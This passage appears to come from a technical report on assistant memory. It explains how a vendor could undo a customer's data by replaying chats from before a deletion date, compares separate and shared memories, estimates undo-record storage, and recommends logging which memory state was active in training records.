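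With these records, the vendor could go back to the state before 9 May and replay the rest. If each customer has a separate memory, the vendor would replay only the later chats of the customer who asked for deletion. If the whole shop shares one memory, at 500 chats a day the vendor would have to replay about 45,000 chats by early August. This is a strong practical reason to keep such memories separate.

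Sparse memory layers would need a list of the slots each update changed and their old contents, which would take about one megabyte for 500 slots at two bytes per number. A sum of bound pairs would need the original text, the strength of each write and any fading since.

In the September training record, the generating-model field should also identify any saved memory state that was active when the assistant wrote each chat.
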